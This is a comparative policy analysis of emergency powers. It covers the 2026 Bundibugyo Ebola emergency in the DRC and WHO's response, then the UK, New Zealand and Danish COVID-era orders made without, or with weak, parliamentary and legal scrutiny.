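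At its third meeting, on 17 November, the committee advised that the emergency should continue. By then, WHO (2026) had counted 11,613 confirmed cases in the DRC, including 5,678 deaths, across 68 health zones in eight provinces. Of the 720 deaths since 28 October, 452 had happened outside treatment centres, which suggests that many patients were still reaching care too late or not at all. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) describes the advice that followed on 25 November, which was to speed up trials of vaccines and treatments, end unsafe injections in clinics, and shorten delays between symptoms and diagnosis.

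### How long the virus spread unseen

The earliest patient in official records was a health worker who fell ill on 24 April. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) reconstructs the next three weeks from public documents. A report of unexplained deaths circulated on social media on 5 May, provincial officials issued an alert on 8 May, and the laboratory in Kinshasa detected the virus on 14 May. By this count, 20 of the 21 days between the first recorded illness and the government's declaration passed before the virus was detected.

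The true interval was much longer. On 10 August, WHO's regional director for Africa said genetic sequencing put the start of the outbreak in February, about three months before it was declared. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) reports that health workers had attributed some early cases to malaria and typhoid. Sequencing cannot give an exact date. An analysis in July had dated the common ancestor of the sampled viruses to around mid-March, with a range from about February to April, but the first human infection may have come earlier.

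Part of the explanation is that many African laboratories use the GeneXpert platform, whose Ebola test looks for the Zaire species, the cause of most outbreaks. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* explains that the test worked as designed and gave a negative result because the patients had a different species, Bundibugyo virus. Samples then had to go to Kinshasa. The gap was foreseeable, because scientists had known about Bundibugyo virus since 2007 and the DRC had an outbreak of it in 2012.

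American aid cuts may have made matters worse. *The cost of blind spots* argues that closing the US aid agency USAID in 2025 weakened outbreak detection around the world. That is plausible in a region that depends on foreign donors, but the same machines would not have detected this virus even with more funding.

### Travel bans against advice

In its statement of 17 May, WHO told countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, because such measures "have no basis in science". The United States announced an entry ban the next day. CDC's *Order* (2026) covered foreign nationals who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, although South Sudan had no confirmed case when the ban began. CDC renewed the order in June, July and August.

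Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) lists other travel restrictions. Jordan and Bahrain suspended entry on 19 May, and Canada announced a 90-day ban on residents of the three countries a week later. In July the United States barred its own citizens in the DRC from taking commercial flights home until they had spent at least 21 days in a third country. It also urged European governments to adopt restrictions before the football World Cup. The European Commission replied that there was no evidence that more border measures were needed.

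The Congolese health minister called the bans discriminatory but admitted that his government's first response had been inadequate, The Washington Times (2026) reports. On a visit to Kampala in June, Tedros asked governments to reconsider their restrictions on Uganda, which was reporting its cases openly. He said the restrictions hurt the economy and did little to stop the disease, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). By October, however, Uganda was itself restricting travel, Euronews' *Ebola* (2026) reports.

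WHO overstated its case when it denied that bans had any scientific basis. A traveller can carry Ebola for up to 21 days without symptoms, so airport screening will miss some infections, and a ban should stop a few of them. But for countries with good hospitals, the case against bans was stronger than the case for them. People with Ebola are not infectious before they have symptoms, and every country outside the DRC that had a case contained it. The bans also affected more than the people they kept out. KLM cancelled its flights to Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, because other countries' entry rules would have applied to its crews. WHO had warned that restrictions could disrupt the logistics of the response and push travellers towards unmonitored crossings.

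### Money and supplies

A PHEIC does not automatically release large sums. By 20 May Tedros had approved $3.9 million from WHO's contingency fund. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, first appealed for $319 million. Africa CDC and WHO soon increased the appeal to $518 million. Xinhua's *1.4 bln USD needed to finance Ebola response* (2026) reports that by 25 June Africa CDC put the need at $1.4 billion, including humanitarian aid. Donors had pledged $910 million by then and had released about $118 million, or 13 percent of the pledges.

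Pledges had grown to over $2.9 billion by late September, according to Cullinan's *Almost $3 Billion Raised For DRC's Ebola Outbreak* (2026). The United States, the biggest funder, had provided $887 million and promised another $267 million for treatment units, burial teams, protective equipment and contact tracing. But a month later donors had disbursed only 35 percent of the roughly $3 billion pledged, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC calls for urgent Ebola funding as cases spread* (2026).

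Because payment was late, some health workers were on strike in August over unpaid wages, and teams reported shortages of protective gear. WHO's advice in May had covered both wages and equipment.

### What a faster alarm could have changed

The formal alarm came about as fast as it could once the laboratory had a result. An alarm on 5 May, when WHO learned of the unexplained deaths, would have come twelve days sooner. Genetic data suggested that the outbreak was doubling roughly every twelve days, so responders might have faced an epidemic half the size. Detection in mid-March would have meant about five fewer doublings, and perhaps a few dozen patients at most. These estimates are rough because the doubling time is uncertain, but they show that detecting the outbreak in mid-March would have helped more than raising the alarm on 5 May.

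Such an early discovery may have been possible. On 9 March, surveillance had detected a suspected Ebola case in North Kivu, the province south of Ituri, but the laboratory results were unresolved. Nobody has shown that this patient belonged to the same outbreak. A local test for several species of Ebola would have given officials a better chance of finding out.

Uganda shows what a prompt response could do after the declaration. It faced the same virus as the DRC, with the same warning and no vaccine, yet it recorded only 20 cases and two deaths before its outbreak ended in August. It was following 436 contacts by 29 May, and it postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract two million people. The comparison is a little unfair to the DRC, which had months of hidden transmission to uncover, while Uganda was dealing with a few imported cases.

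Insecurity, which no wording in an international declaration could have ended, explains much of the remaining difference. Ituri alone had about a million displaced people, and fighting had intensified in the two months before the declaration. On 21 May attackers burned two treatment tents at a hospital in Rwampara while six patients were being treated there. In August, 60 to 70 percent of new cases were people whom contact tracers had not been monitoring. WHO described rising insecurity in November as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response.

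The lack of a vaccine mattered too. The 2018 epidemic struck the same two provinces, also during a conflict, but responders had a vaccine against the Zaire species. That epidemic caused about 3,500 cases in nearly two years, while the 2026 epidemic caused more than three times as many in six months. The vaccine cannot explain the whole difference, because the two responses also differed in their funding and start. On 27 August, health workers in the DRC began to receive Ervebo, the vaccine used in the earlier epidemic, although nobody knew whether it protected people against Bundibugyo virus (WHO, 2026). A few days later, WHO (2026) judged the evidence still insufficient.

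Health workers ended the Bundibugyo outbreaks of 2007 and 2012 without a vaccine. Early detection can therefore make up for the lack of a vaccine, at least while an outbreak is small. After three months of undetected spread, the DRC needed money, security and medical products. Declaring a PHEIC allowed WHO to ask others to provide these, but not to require it.

### Africa CDC's separate alarm

The Director-General of Africa CDC can declare a public health emergency of continental security independently of WHO. The agency declared one for mpox on 13 August 2024, one day before WHO declared a PHEIC, and another for Ebola on 18 May 2026, one day after WHO did.

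The main argument for a second alarm is that WHO has sometimes been late. A continental agency might have acted while WHO delayed in 2014, and it has less reason to discount an outbreak that threatens only its own region. It can also bring African governments into the response as donors. Cullinan reports that 27 African countries contributed in 2026.

Separate emergency declarations by WHO and Africa CDC can also confuse governments, especially when they conflict. WHO ended its mpox emergency in September 2025 while Africa CDC kept its own in force, so a health minister could cite whichever decision fit the budget. Separate appeals may also compete for the same donors. In 2026 the two bodies addressed this with a joint six-month plan, which WHO (2026) announced on 5 June. Within three weeks, however, Africa CDC was publicizing a much higher funding estimate that also covered humanitarian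 needs.

On balance, the second alarm seems worth keeping. It gained a day in 2024 and nothing in 2026, so its value depends on a future emergency where WHO hesitates for weeks. The two bodies would cause less confusion if they published a shared risk assessment and explained any difference between their decisions.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

In May 2025, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that covers matters the Regulations handle poorly or not at all. Berman and Sharma (2024), in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)*, list the lack of "deep prevention" among the main shortcomings of the 2005 Regulations. This means stopping diseases at their source, for example before they pass from animals to people.

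The agreement addresses the sovereignty objection in a clause that denies WHO's Secretariat, including the Director-General, any authority to change or dictate national laws and policies, or to require states to ban travellers, impose vaccination or order lockdowns. The agreement is more explicit on this point than the Regulations, though the legal result is much the same.

The most contested part of the WHO Pandemic Agreement is an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Laboratories need samples and genetic sequences quickly to develop tests and vaccines. Developing countries, where many dangerous outbreaks begin, want a guaranteed share of the resulting products in return. Countries with large pharmaceutical industries worry that strict conditions would slow research and discourage companies from taking part. Under the agreement's outline, participating manufacturers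 would aim to give WHO access to 20 percent of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency, donating at least half of that share.

That promise would not have applied to the Ebola outbreak, which never reached the higher level and had no proven vaccine to share. A working system for sharing samples might still have encouraged companies to start developing a Bundibugyo vaccine before 2026, although a vaccine for a rare disease of poor regions would earn them little profit in any case.

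The Assembly was due to settle the annex in May 2026, but the deadline is now May 2027. States cannot sign the agreement until the annex is ready. Sixty of them must then ratify it before it takes effect, and it will bind only the states that ratify it.

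## The United Kingdom: lockdown by ministerial regulation

When the British government prepared to confine people in England to their homes in March 2020, it had two emergency laws in force and a third before Parliament. Ministers did not use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which placed the strictest demands on them. They relied instead on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which let them make law by regulation and seek Parliament's approval up to four weeks later. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland made their own rules because health is mostly devolved.

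### Three statutes

Part 2 of the 2004 Act is the nearest thing in British law to a general state of emergency. It lets ministers make regulations containing any provision they consider appropriate for dealing with an emergency, including amendments to Acts of Parliament. They must satisfy three conditions, which officials call the triple lock: an emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur; the measures must be necessary and urgent; and they must be appropriate and proportionate. The regulations lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days, and they expire after 30 days in any case. Ministers can then make them again, subject to another vote. Parliament can amend or cancel them at any time. These safeguards exist partly because a joint committee of both Houses examined the bill in draft, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's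 *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021).

The 1984 Act brought together older laws on infectious disease. Parliament amended it in 2008, after SARS, partly to implement the International Health Regulations. The amendments let ministers make regulations about health risks whether or not there is an emergency. Before COVID-19, ministers had last used these powers in 2010, for routine matters such as requiring doctors to report certain diseases. Parliament must normally approve important domestic regulations in draft. Section 45R lets a minister skip this step by declaring that he or she considers the matter too urgent. The regulations can then take effect immediately, and both Houses have 28 days to approve them.

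Ministers introduced the Coronavirus Act 2020 on 19 March, and Parliament passed it in three sitting days. Officials had drafted an early version after Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 simulation of an influenza outbreak, but nobody had consulted Parliament about that draft. The Act covered matters such as the return of retired health workers, sick pay and the handling of the dead. It gave ministers no general lockdown power for England, but it gave the Scottish and Northern Irish governments powers copied from the 1984 Act.

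| | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | 1984 Act, urgent procedure | Coronavirus Act 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | The triple lock | A health risk, and the minister's opinion that the matter is urgent | Different for each power |
| Parliament's approval | Within 7 days | Within 28 days | Commons vote every six months on keeping the Act |
| Expiry | 30 days | None required | Two years, extendable by six months |
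| Can Parliament amend the rules? | Yes | No | Only by passing another Act, once in force |

### Why ministers chose the 1984 Act

Michael Gove, the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, told MPs in April 2020 that the 2004 Act was for a "bolt from the blue", while the pandemic had developed gradually. Lord Bethell, a junior health minister, later said that using the Act would have risked defeat in court, because the government had known about the pandemic in advance. The *Government response to the Lords Constitution Committee's report on COVID-19* added that it was always preferable to use existing powers, and that the 1984 Act was designed for epidemics.

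Gove's explanation is hard to square with the 2004 Act, which expressly covers an emergency that is about to occur. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, told the Lords committee that neither the Act nor the official guidance on it supported his argument. His explanation also fits badly with what ministers did next, because after considering the pandemic too gradual for the 2004 Act, they repeatedly declared it too urgent for a prior vote under the 1984 Act. A threat can build for weeks and still require new rules overnight, but those rules would probably have been urgent enough for either statute.

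A better reason is section 21(5) of the 2004 Act, which prevents ministers from using the Act if existing legislation gives them equivalent powers that they can rely on without the risk of serious delay. Lady Hale and Lord Sumption, both former Supreme Court judges, and the barrister Tom Hickman identified this section as a possible barrier, although all three wanted closer parliamentary scrutiny.

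Section 21(5) largely explains why the safeguards of 2004 did not constrain ministers in 2020. The safeguards applied only to regulations made under one statute, and ministers could impose the same lockdown under another. Section 21(5) even favoured the looser statute, because its test covers the powers each law grants but not the checks on those powers. Its purpose is sensible, which is to stop a government from taking a power to amend any Act of Parliament when a narrower law will do. But when Parliament added the new health powers in 2008, it did not include safeguards to match those of 2004.

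The law did not clearly require the government to choose the 1984 Act over the 2004 Act. Several lawyers doubted in 2020 that the 1984 Act could justify confining a whole population. If they were right, it did not offer an equivalent power, and section 21(5) did not prevent ministers from using the 2004 Act. Ministers therefore faced some legal risk under either statute, and the 1984 Act required far fewer votes. Many witnesses told the committee that the choice had let the government avoid scrutiny, though this does not prove that was the motive. Devolution may also have influenced the choice, since the 2004 Act would have let the UK government regulate for the whole United Kingdom after only consulting the devolved governments.

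The government had other ways to give Parliament more control. It could have put a lockdown power for England into the Coronavirus Bill, which was before Parliament when the lockdown began. A longer debate might have used up valuable time, but MPs did manage to amend the bill to protect religious burial practices. Parliament could not have scrutinised a lockdown power closely in three days. The main gain in control would have come later, if the power had been subject to the Act's expiry date and six-monthly votes. Ministers could also have kept using the 1984 Act and voluntarily written a 30-day limit into each set of regulations. Many of the regulations did have expiry dates, but these were typically six to twelve months away.

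The 2004 Act would also have had drawbacks. Parliament would have had to vote many times as every regulation was remade each month, often on large batches of rules, and some of the votes would have become routine. The Lords committee accepted this but still thought that using the Act, even for a few weeks while Parliament passed a better law, could have improved oversight.

### Three days without a law

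Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced the lockdown on television on 23 March. He said that people must stay at home and that the government would immediately close shops selling non-essential goods and stop public gatherings of more than two people. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, told the Commons the next day that these were rules, not advice, and that the police would enforce them. But the regulations that made it an offence to leave home without a reasonable excuse did not come into force until 26 March.

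The urgent procedure was fast enough to avoid this gap. Ministers had used it for business closure regulations that took effect on 21 March, two days before they laid them before Parliament. The delay may have done little harm to public health, since the announcement probably kept many people at home from the first evening, but for three days ministers described the rules as law before they had legal force.

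The confusion continued after the regulations were in force. The government's website listed the duty to stay at home, which was law, alongside advice to keep two metres apart and wash one's hands. In a survey by researchers at the University of York and the Nuffield Foundation, 94 percent of respondents thought the law prohibited deliberately coming within two metres of other people. Official guidance allowed one form of exercise a day, but the regulations for England never set that limit. In July, Hancock tweeted that from midnight people in parts of northern England could not meet other households indoors. The regulations followed several days later, on 5 August.

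Schools closed to most children from 23 March to 1 June without any legal order. The Coronavirus Act gave ministers the power to close them, but they instead asked schools and parents to cooperate, and later suspended the offence of failing to send a child to school. Alison Young, a law professor at Cambridge, told the Lords committee that this informal approach made government decisions harder to challenge, because advice was not open to judicial review as regulations were.

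Police and prosecutors made serious mistakes. The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the cases brought between March 2020 and February 2021 and found that all 252 charges under the Coronavirus Act were wrong, as were about 16 percent of charges under the lockdown regulations. Constant changes to the regulations may explain some of the errors under them, but the Act did not change, as Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out, so the mistakes under it suggest poor training or poor checking.

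### What Parliament saw, and when

Ministers had laid 425 coronavirus statutory instruments before Parliament by the end of the 2019–21 session, using powers from 120 Acts. Only 25 of the instruments needed Parliament's approval in draft, while another 398 became law before Parliament saw them.

The second figure overstates the problem because it includes minor and technical rules, which ministers often make this way in ordinary times. A rule can also become law some time before it takes effect. The number of instruments made under the urgent procedure of the 1984 Act is a better guide to the use of emergency power. The House of Lords Constitution Committee puts it at 86 in one place and 99 in another. Those instruments included the most severe restrictions, and ministers alone decided that each was urgent.

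The urgent procedure was harder to justify for face coverings than for the first lockdown, whose urgency few people would dispute. The government first advised people to wear face coverings on 11 May 2020. It then used the urgent procedure each time it made them compulsory in various places, by regulations that took effect on 15 June, 24 July, 8 August and 22 August. Ministers later defended their general use of the procedure by saying that approval in draft usually takes six to eight weeks. By that estimate, if they had started in May, Parliament could have voted on the July rules before they took effect, more than ten weeks after the first advice.

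Voting late also gave Parliament little control over the rules. When it debated the third set of amendments to the first lockdown regulations, the fourth was already in force. Hickman observed that nobody seemed to know what would happen if either House rejected rules that had already taken effect and been amended. Members could not change the wording, so they could only accept the rules or risk legal chaos. Ministers also gave the public little warning. They published the "rule of six", which made it a crime to gather in groups of more than six, 30 minutes before it came into force.

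The Speaker of the Commons complained on 30 September 2020 that the government had shown "total disregard for the House". Hancock promised the same day that MPs would vote on significant national measures before they took effect "wherever possible". This was a real concession to political pressure, but it let the government decide which measures were significant and when a prior vote was possible.

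### *Dolan* and the limits of judicial review

The main legal challenge to the lockdown was *Dolan v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*. The claimants argued mainly that the 1984 Act did not plainly authorize an order for everyone to stay at home, and also that the regulations were unnecessary, too broad and disproportionate. English courts expect Parliament to use clear words if a statute is to let ministers override basic liberties, and much of the 1984 Act concerns infected people and contaminated places.

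The High Court rejected the claim in July 2020, and the Court of Appeal did the same on 1 December. Both held that the Act allowed general measures of this kind and that Parliament had a pandemic in mind when it created the powers. They also held that urgency and proportionality were for the minister to judge. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal.

Parliament passed the 2008 amendments after SARS to deal with a wide range of health threats, which supports the courts' reading. The critics' best point was that Parliament had never properly debated the power to impose a lockdown, though a measure can be lawful without such debate. Members of Parliament in 2008 may never have imagined that a minister would use the Act to confine millions of healthy people, and nobody asked their successors to approve that power in 2020.

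*Dolan* also shows the limits of the supervision by judges that Dyzenhaus recommends. The claimants had a proper hearing, so this was no legal black hole. But the Court of Appeal ruled eight months after the lockdown began, and it left the minister to judge urgency. That made Parliament the main check on the urgent procedure, and Parliament usually voted on rules that were already in force.

### Speed, legality, effect and ending

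The British regime was slow, but the law did not cause the delay. The first lockdown became legally binding 56 days after WHO declared a PHEIC. Ministers had the necessary power throughout, and the regulations took them three days once they decided to act.

The record on legality is mixed. *Dolan* settled that the regulations had a legal basis, but the orders of 23 March had none until the 26th, and some of what officials presented as law never had one. The police enforced many of the rules with fixed penalty notices, which are fines issued without a trial, and people had no formal way to appeal against them. The lack of an appeal comes closer to Dyzenhaus's grey hole than anything in *Dolan*.

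Most people seem to have complied. Susan Michie, a psychologist who advised the government, said in January 2021 that almost 90 percent of people were following the rules. It is much harder to tell how much the law contributed. Many people treated the two-metre advice as binding even though ignoring it was not a crime, which suggests that a clear and serious message could change behaviour without criminal penalties. But they may have taken the advice seriously because they believed the police could enforce it.

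The restrictions ended, most of them before ministers replied to the Lords committee in 2021. The Coronavirus Act had an expiry date, but the powers in the 1984 Act do not, because they were never emergency powers in the strict sense. Ministers can still use the urgent procedure.

### Attempts to tighten the law

Accountability has mostly come through reports. In June 2021, the Lords committee recommended that regulations under the 1984 Act expire after three months unless both Houses renewed them. It wanted Parliament to vote on regulations before they took effect wherever possible, and within 21 days otherwise. It also asked the government to separate law from advice in its guidance, reconsider section 21(5), and review its emergency powers without waiting for the public inquiry.

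The UK Government accepted little of this. It argued that ministers already reviewed restrictions every 7 to 35 days, and that one expiry rule would not suit every measure. Even frequent reviews by the minister who made the rules are a poor substitute for a vote. The government did agree to consider section 21(5) in its next review of the 2004 Act. Hansard's *Covid-19 and the Use and Scrutiny of Emergency Powers (Constitution Committee Report)* (2022) records that the Lords did not debate the report until 21 June 2022, more than a year after its publication.

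By then the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022) had recommended keeping the triple lock. The only change it proposed to Part 2 was abolishing the outdated post of regional coordinator. It confirmed that ministers had considered using the emergency powers for COVID-19 and that no government had ever used them. It also argued that the strict conditions helped ensure that emergency laws went through Parliament in the normal way where possible. In 2020, however, ministers had made the lockdown rules under the urgent procedure of the 1984 Act.

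The Independent Commission on UK Public Health Emergency Powers, a group of lawyers, public health specialists and experts on Parliament, reported in 2024. Its chair was Sir Jack Beatson, a former appeal judge. After comparing the United Kingdom with ten other countries, it rejected the 2004 Act as the general tool for epidemics and proposed to put stronger safeguards into the 1984 Act. Its main recommendations were:

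- Ministers could use the urgent procedure only after declaring an "urgent health situation", having consulted the chief medical officer.
- Parliament would approve the declaration in advance or, if that was impracticable, within 14 days.
- The declaration would lapse after two months unless Parliament voted to extend it.
- Each set of urgent regulations would need approval within 14 days and would expire after two months.
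- A special committee with an opposition chair would examine the government's response.

This is a better answer to the problem of 2020 than persuading ministers to use the 2004 Act, because the checks would apply to the law they are most likely to choose. The opposition chair is close to what Ackerman proposed, but the Commission would let a simple majority renew the emergency indefinitely. A government with a large majority could therefore keep its emergency powers as long as its own members stayed loyal, though it would have to explain itself every two months.

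The Commission and the Lords committee agree on much, but they were not wholly independent. Hickman and Fox gave evidence to the committee and later sat on the Commission, and King advised the committee and was a member of the Commission. The Commission also did not study the role of the courts, so it did not consider whether judges should examine a minister's claim of urgency.

In March 2026 the UK Government broadly agreed with recommendations from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, including better scrutiny of emergency powers and another review of the 2004 Act. On 14 July it opened a public call for views on the Act. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) cites the Inquiry's suggestion that Part 2 could serve as an interim framework early in a serious emergency, until Parliament passes a more specific law. The Lords committee had made much the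 same suggestion five years earlier.

The call for views asks whether the triple lock is still appropriate but does not single out section 21(5). If that provision stays as it is, ministers in the next epidemic could again conclude that the 1984 Act prevents them from using the 2004 Act, even for a few weeks.

The document discusses COVID-19 but does not mention AI. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan: 2026 Implementation Report* (Cabinet Office, 2026), a July progress report on a plan from the year before, does list AI among the country's longer-term challenges, alongside cyberattacks and deepfakes. It does not connect AI with the 2004 Act, although the Act's definition of an emergency is broad enough to cover some AI crises. The call for views closed on 4 October, and the government promised to respond within 12 weeks.

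## New Zealand and Denmark: orders given without legal power

In March 2020 British ministers presented the lockdown as law three days before it became law. New Zealand's government did much the same for nine days, and a court later ruled that it had unlawfully limited people's rights. Denmark's government went further in November 2020, when it ordered the killing of every farmed mink in the country. It had no legal power to require this of farmers whose animals were healthy and outside the zones around infected farms. New Zealand and Denmark both changed the legal position afterwards, so their cases show how ratification after the fact works in practice.

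### New Zealand's existing powers

Section 70 of New Zealand's Health Act 1956 gives medical officers of health, who are public health doctors, special powers against infectious disease. They may use these powers with the health minister's authorization, during a state of emergency, or while an epidemic notice is in force. The Director-General of Health, who heads the health ministry, may use them anywhere in the country if medically qualified.

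Two of these powers mattered most in 2020. Paragraph (m) lets the officer close all premises of a stated kind and forbid people to congregate in outdoor places of recreation. Paragraph (f) lets the officer require people to be isolated or quarantined. The wording largely dates from a 1900 statute, and officials later used similar powers against smallpox, influenza and polio. In 1925 they closed every school in the country and banned children across the North Island from theatres and other public places.

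Parliament unanimously passed the Epidemic Preparedness Act 2006 amid fears of avian influenza. The Act added the epidemic notice, which the prime minister issues with the health minister's agreement. The notice activates section 70 and allows the government to modify other statutes without waiting for Parliament. By 25 March 2020 an epidemic notice was in force and the government had declared a national state of emergency, so the Director-General had every power he needed for a lockdown.

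### Nine days without an order to stay at home

Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced the lockdown on 23 March, when New Zealand had about a hundred confirmed cases and no deaths. The lockdown began just before midnight on 25 March, 55 days after WHO declared a PHEIC. England's lockdown became law at almost the same time, but its epidemic was much further along.

Ardern told people to stay at home and avoid contact with anyone outside their household, or "bubble". She and the police commissioner warned that the police would enforce this. On the evening of 25 March, an emergency alert told mobile phone users they had to remain wherever they stayed that night.

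The only order in force covered much less. Director-General Ashley Bloomfield had made it that day under paragraph (m). It closed all premises except homes, essential businesses and a few others, and it required people to keep their distance in outdoor places of recreation. It did not require anyone to stay at home. The New Zealand Law Society's *Case testing the legal basis for New Zealand's COVID-19 response is heard* points out that people could still legally visit each other's houses.

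Bloomfield closed the gap on 3 April with an order under paragraph (f) that required everyone to stay at home except for essential journeys. By 30 March the police had already arrested three people for persistent breaches of the lockdown. Prosecutors brought 25 charges under the health and civil defence laws for conduct during the nine days, but the judges who later examined the period did not know whether the health charges were for breaching the supposed duty to stay at home.

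### The *Borrowdale* judgment

Andrew Borrowdale, a former parliamentary lawyer, challenged the lockdown in court. He accepted that the restrictions would have been reasonable if the law had provided for them. In *Borrowdale v Director-General of Health* (2020), three judges of the New Zealand High Court agreed with him about the nine days and rejected the rest of his case.

The government's lawyers argued that the announcements were guidance, which people had followed voluntarily. The judges disagreed, because ministers and officials had repeatedly said "must" and threatened enforcement. They reasoned that a threat from people in power can limit a right before the police arrest anyone. Otherwise, a government ban on churchgoing would not limit religious freedom until an officer stopped someone from entering a church.

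The lawyers also argued that the announcements themselves exercised the power in paragraph (f), which does not require a written order. But Ardern had no power under section 70, and Bloomfield, who did, had only urged and encouraged people to stay at home. On 27 March he told reporters that he had used the power to close premises and ban gatherings. The High Court held that a power backed by criminal penalties must be used unequivocally and in precise terms. That seems right, because if a prime minister's press conference could count as a medical officer's order, people would struggle to know what the law required, and the officer's independent decision would mean little.

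The judges found the requirement to stay at home necessary, reasonable and proportionate, but declared that it had breached the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990 because it was not "prescribed by law". A limit on rights meets that standard only if the law states it clearly enough for people to know what they must do. The judges considered the decision to make a declaration "finely balanced", since Bloomfield could have made the restrictions lawful by issuing an order.

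The judges thought the speakers had most likely been "simply mistaken" about what the order covered or what the police could enforce. Bloomfield said the absolute priority had been to get the lockdown in place and that some details had to wait. This justifies a delay of a day or two better than one of nine days, because the missing order did not need a vote in Parliament.

The High Court upheld all the written orders, including the use of paragraph (f) to isolate the whole population. Borrowdale appealed the ruling on the orders and lost in November 2021. The Court of Appeal found that Parliament had intended to give Bloomfield this authority, according to RNZ's *Appeal over legality of 2020 Covid-19 level 4 lockdown dismissed* (2021). It also found that he had not unlawfully left other officials to decide which businesses were essential. The appeal did not change the declaration about the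 nine days.

The ruling had little effect on the government. According to RNZ (2020), David Parker, the attorney-general, said the government did not think the ruling had any consequences. People had mostly obeyed the announcements anyway. New Zealand recorded no new cases on 4 May and had counted 22 deaths by 9 June, but it is impossible to tell from the nine days how much legal force added to compliance, because most people believed the rules were already law.

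### A statute written for COVID-19

In May, Parliament had already created a new basis for restrictions by passing the COVID-19 Public Health Response Act 2020. It passed the Act in two days without committee scrutiny, and the opposition parties National and ACT voted against it. The Human Rights Commission called the process "a great failure of our democratic process", according to The Lawyer Mag's *Parliamentary select committee to review COVID-19 legal framework*. The law firm Buddle Findlay (2020) noted that Parker still maintained the government had used its earlier powers lawfully.

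The Act put elected politicians in charge of most orders. According to New Zealand Parliament's *COVID-19 Public Health Response Bill*, the health minister had to consider the Director-General's advice and consult the prime minister and the justice minister before making an order. The government had to publish each order 48 hours before it took effect, unless the matter was urgent.

An order lapsed after 60 days unless the House of Representatives approved it, according to a paper from the Parliament of Victoria in Australia. The political blog No Right Turn (2020) describes a tighter limit of ten sitting days or 60 calendar days, whichever was shorter. The Act itself also lapsed unless the House renewed it every 90 days. The House told a committee to review the Act before the first renewal vote, which partly made up for the lack of scrutiny in May.

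New Zealand's limit for a single order could be looser than England's 28 days. But the government had to defend the whole regime at a renewal vote every 90 days, and the English health powers had no similar requirement. An amending bill ended those votes in 2022. According to the New Zealand Government, the bill also narrowed the powers and set the Act to end two years later.

The Act did not retroactively legalize the first nine days of the lockdown, so the High Court could still rule on them three months later. Courts also reviewed orders made under the new Act. In November 2025 the Court of Appeal dismissed a challenge to two sets of mask rules in *New Health New Zealand Incorporated v Minister for Covid-19 Response* (2025).

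### The Danish mink order

By the autumn of 2020 the coronavirus was spreading on Danish mink farms. On 1 October a committee of ministers decided to kill all infected herds and any other herd within 7.8 kilometres of one. On 2 November Kåre Mølbak, of the national infectious disease institute, warned the mink industry that a mutated form of the virus could threaten future vaccines. The government's coordination committee met by video the following night and decided to kill all the mink, including healthy breeding animals. Mette Frederiksen, the prime minister, announced this on television on 4 November.

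Denmark had 15 million mink, according to B.T.'s *Sidste minkavlere må vente til 2028 for at få erstatningssag afgjort* (2026), although Bloomberg's *Danish Premier 'Grossly Misled' the Public on Mink Culling, Probe Finds* (2022) gives 17 million. Ministers also offered farmers a bonus for killing their animals quickly, again without a legal basis.

Officials had seen the legal problem weeks earlier. Folketinget's *Beretning om Minkkommissionens beretning* (2022), a report by a Danish parliamentary committee, quotes the official inquiry's findings. In September, environment ministry officials wrote in an annex that killing every herd would require a change in the law. The covering paper for the ministers' meeting of 1 October repeated the point, and three ministries were supposed to prepare the legal basis in case the government needed it, but they did not.

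The final annexes for the meeting on 3 November, which discussed the legal basis for two narrower options, went out six minutes before it began. Frederiksen decided to go ahead without a break for reading. She asked three or four times whether killing all the mink was necessary, but not whether it was legal.

She later argued that a government cannot open every meeting by discussing legal authority and that officials should raise any problem at the start. The inquiry replied that officials could hardly have raised a problem with a decision their papers had not foreseen. Its answer is persuasive, especially since there was time to check. At the same meeting, ministers postponed a decision on restrictions for people in North Jutland to a later meeting because the details were not ready.

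The inquiry found that Mogens Jensen, the environment and food minister, learned on 5 November that the government lacked the legal power to order the cull. His ministry began to draft a bill. The next day the food agency wrote to every mink farmer about the cull, and on 7 November Jensen supported it at a press conference without mentioning the legal problem. Frederiksen and the public found out on 8 November. On 11 November Jensen told a parliamentary committee that he had first heard of the problem at the weekend, which the inquiry found to be untrue. He left office on 19 November.

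The government asked Folketinget to pass the bill urgently but could not get the three-quarters majority needed to shorten the normal timetable. The law, which also banned mink farming temporarily, passed on 21 December, almost seven weeks after the order.

### The Mink Commission and the political verdict

Folketinget set up the inquiry, known as the Mink Commission, in April 2021 under a new procedure that required a judge as chair. The commission reported on 30 June 2022 that the announcements of 4 November had been "grossly misleading" and amounted to a clearly unlawful instruction to public authorities. It also accepted that neither Frederiksen nor Jensen had known this on the day. This was generous to Jensen, who had read the October paper, but the commission believed that he no longer remembered it.

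The commission could assess whether there were grounds to hold officials liable, but the law left the question of ministers' liability to the Danish parliament, Folketinget. The commission found such grounds against several senior officials, including the national police chief and the top civil servants in three ministries, among them the prime minister's. This arrangement leaves politicians to judge their own leaders, and they split largely into supporters and opponents of the government.

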